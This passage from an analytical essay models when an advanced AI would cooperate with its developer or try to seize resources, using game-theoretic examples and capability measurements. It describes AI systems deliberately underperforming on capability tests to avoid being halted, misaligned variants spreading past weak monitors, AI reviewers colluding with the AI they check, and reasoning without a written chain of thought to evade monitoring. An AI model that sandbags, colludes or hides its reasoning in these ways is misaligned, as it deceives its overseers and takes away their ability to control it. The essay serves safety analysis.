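The model doesn't include a sandbox or the probability that a seizure succeeds, so it can't show what better controls would achieve. It shows why a sanction of fixed size becomes less effective as V grows, and the formula for E gives the same result. In the first example, adding a sanction of 5 units for a failed seizure would extend cooperation from 2.7 months to about 5.5, but V would then outgrow the sanction too.

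### Capability that an AI has reason to hide

If the controls can't keep up, people could stop developing more capable AI until the controls catch up. In another of Mohseni's models, people can halt after the first of two periods and keep the agreement they have, or continue and bargain with a stronger AI later. They halt if they expect the later agreement to leave them worse off. They may halt even if continuing could have benefited both sides, because an AI that is gaining power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. A device that bound the AI to those terms would solve the problem, but people would have to build it while they could still halt.

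People have to know how capable an AI is to halt it at the right time. Mohseni shows that they may not be able to learn this from tests. He assumes that people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and that such AIs are fairly rare, so people let an AI continue if it appears weak. A highly capable AI can then avoid being halted by deliberately doing badly on the tests.

Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI, hiding its capability subtracts 1 from what it gains, and the tests expose 60 percent of attempts to hide. An honest AI gets nothing, because people halt it. An AI that hides has a 40 percent chance of continuing, which is worth 4, so it gains 3 on average. The tests would have to expose more than 90 percent of attempts to make hiding worse for the AI than honesty.

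An aligned AI has the same reason to hide its capabilities as a misaligned one if it values continuing to operate, so hiding them is not evidence of misalignment. In Mohseni's model, every highly capable AI hides its capabilities, so capability tests fail in exactly the cases where people need them. Mohseni cites experiments in which researchers got language models to underperform deliberately on these tests, so models can already do this, at least when prompted or trained to.

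Mohseni recommends against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. A developer could, for instance, respond to high capability by tightening controls and letting the AI keep working. If a role under those controls is worth 8 to the AI, hiding its capability could gain it at most 2 more, with a 40 percent chance of success. The expected gain is 0.8, which is less than the cost of hiding. Preserving some of C therefore helps a developer learn what its AI can do, as well as giving the AI a reason to cooperate.

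A developer that relies only on tests could believe that V was constant while it was doubling. Carlsmith suggests that developers also predict what an AI can do, based on its training data, its other abilities and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used in training. If a model did much worse than predicted, the developer would have a reason to investigate before widening its access.

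### Sanctions and the spread of misaligned variants

So far we have treated the AI as a single party, but developers copy, modify and retire many variants of their models. Mohseni asks which variants spread if those that keep more resources grow faster. An aligned variant leaves people a share x_a of the resources it controls, and a misaligned variant leaves them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q (not to be confused with the chance that a seizure succeeds) and then take away a fraction σ of its resources.

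A misaligned variant loses σq on average, while an aligned one gives up x_a. Misaligned variants therefore spread if

σq < x_a

Suppose σ is 0.5, q is 0.4 and x_a is 0.1. A misaligned variant keeps 80 percent of its resources on average and an aligned one keeps 90 percent, so misaligned variants die out. If q fell to 0.15, misaligned variants would keep 92.5 percent and take over.

The danger is greater if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because misaligned monitors may report nothing. If 40 percent of variants are misaligned, the chance of detection falls from 0.4 to 0.24 and the average loss falls to 12 percent, which is still enough to make misaligned variants decline. Above 50 percent, the average loss is too small to stop them from spreading. At 60 percent, for example, it is only 8 percent.

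Mohseni expects detection to become harder as AIs become more capable, which would lower the tipping point. If the initial chance of detection fell from 0.4 to 0.25, misaligned variants would take over once they passed 20 percent of the population, down from 50 percent. Harsher sanctions can offset some of this. At a detection chance of 0.4, taking everything from a detected variant would raise the tipping point from 50 to 75 percent. Mohseni recommends drawing the monitors from outside the population, which would remove the tipping point.

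In one of his calculated examples, detection weakens as capability rises. If the mix of variants stays the same, people fall below their pre-AI standard when AI reaches about 180 times its starting capability. If misaligned variants can spread quickly, this happens at about seven times its starting capability.

The assumption about growth fits less well inside a company than in a market where customers adopt whichever agents earn them the most and rarely check how. A company's staff decide which models to run, and they can retire one that misbehaves even if it does excellent work. Mohseni counts retirement as a sanction, so it still depends on somebody noticing the misbehavior.

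### How fast capability is growing

The race calculation assumed that V doubles every four months. Estimates of how fast AI agents are improving give similar figures, but they don't measure V. The best known measure is METR's 50 percent time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the time a human expert would need for a task that an agent is expected to complete in half of its attempts. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent can work alone.

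Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

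Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon doubled while the 80 percent horizon rose by 6 percent. The intervals are so wide that either change could be mostly noise. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which made it difficult to tell how much more it could do. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

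The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In the first example, cooperation would end about three weeks sooner if V doubled every 131 days instead of every 165. In a later note, METR (2026) found that one statistical choice, capping task length at eight hours, would lower the 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent.

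A steady doubling time for AI time horizons doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

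Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they did worse than people.

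Progress on AI companies' own work looks slower than progress on benchmarks. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. That would put their 50 percent horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, at no more than a few hours for this work, whereas METR measured 12 hours for a model released in February. Success also varied by type of task, with rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AIs can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

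Other evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. METR, for example, found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

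If more capable AI keeps speeding up AI research, doubling times will shorten. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Even a much milder acceleration would disrupt a developer's plans. The developer that cut q to a tenth had 16 months, enough for V to double four times. If each doubling took 20 percent less time than the one before, those four doublings would take less than 12 months.

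### Why these measures give neither V nor q

An agent's time horizon could double without any change in V if everything valuable stayed out of its reach. V could also rise if the company gave the same agent more access. V also depends on what the AI wants, which a test of programming skill does not measure.

q depends on how skilled the AI is compared with the people and systems trying to stop it, but METR's tasks contain no opponent. They also test one agent at a time, whereas hundreds of agents worked together against Hugging Face. It isn't even clear which horizon would matter most. A seizure that fails after one mistake requires a very reliable agent, and METR says it would need many more tasks to measure reliability of 99 percent. A seizure that thousands of agents can each attempt may need only one success.

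Results from hacking tests are closer to what a developer needs to know, but they have similar gaps. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but two models in one simulation are not enough to establish a growth rate. Completion rates also depend on both skill and willingness, so Sol may have been able to complete more attacks than it tried. The simulation also could not show how long either model would have kept what it took from a real company, or how much that would have been worth to the model.

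One measurement does bear on q, because monitoring works better if an AI has to write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra's 50 percent time horizon without a written chain of thought was probably 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, from mathematics alone, was 30 minutes. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models would reach about 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

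A human would probably need much longer than 30 minutes to plan a lasting seizure, so Astra may still have to write most of such a plan down. But an AI could work out more of the individual steps without writing them down, which leaves reviewers less to find. If a developer's estimate of q depends on reading the AI's reasoning, this result is a reason to raise that estimate.

The skills an agent needs to seize resources may also improve at different rates. In METR's study of four companies, agents were weaker at hiding than at engineering. If that gap persists, the amount agents could briefly take may grow faster than their chance of keeping it. That would make T especially important for the next few generations of models.

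### AI that helps the defenders

More capable AI also helps the people trying to contain it. It can search a company's software for weaknesses, repair them and review other agents' work faster and on a larger scale than people can. If this help improves as fast as V grows, halving q every four months may become realistic.

Human effort alone seems unlikely to keep that pace. OpenAI reports that its documented research work on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September, which is a doubling about every ten months. Even if each doubling halved q, which is optimistic, the AI in the first example would cooperate for only about 4.6 months.

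Carlsmith sees the best opportunity in AIs that are too weak to overpower humanity, given its countermeasures, but capable enough to greatly improve those countermeasures. But he expects their abilities to be uneven, so a model that is roughly human-level overall might still devise plans that people can't recognize.

This unevenness also limits how much AI systems can help. An AI that finds a security flaw can prove the flaw exists by exploiting it in a test, and a developer can check that a repair works. Deciding what to test for is harder. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. For now, AI may be much better at repairing known kinds of weakness than at finding ones a company hasn't considered.

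Defenders must also be able to trust the AI that helps them. Carlsmith calls AI labor trusted if a developer can assume that it isn't secretly working against the developer's safety efforts. This includes a very weak model such as GPT-4 but not another copy of the AI under review. Trusted models are safe to use partly because they are weak. They therefore fall further behind the AI they review with each generation, unless the developer can establish that a stronger model also deserves trust.

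Suppose a developer replaces an AI's human reviewers with AI reviewers. If the new reviewers are honest, the AI's chance of a permanent seizure falls from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent. If they collude with it, the chance rises to 5 percent. If the AI doesn't know which kind it faces, the change lowers its expected chance of success only if it thinks collusion is less than about 8 percent likely. If it knows that the reviewers will collude, E is about 52, more than five times the value of cooperating.

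The developer can avoid most of this risk by keeping the human reviewers and adding AI reviewers. As long as people check as carefully as before, q stays at 0.5 percent if the AIs collude and falls if the AI reviewers are honest. Using both kinds of reviewer costs more, and people may become less careful if they assume that the AI has already checked everything. This approach also becomes less useful as more of the AI's plans go beyond what people can recognize.

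The help also has to reach the defenders fast enough. Rodriguez points out that each faster cycle of development leaves less time to verify that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build the next one. The models that help the defenders also speed up the research that raises V. Suppose that without AI help, V would double every eight months and q would halve every eight months, so the AI would keep cooperating. If AI makes capability research twice as fast but defensive work only one and a half times as fast, the AI would stop cooperating after about 11 months. To prevent this, the developer would have to assign more of its AI labor to defense or slow its capability research until the defenses catch up.
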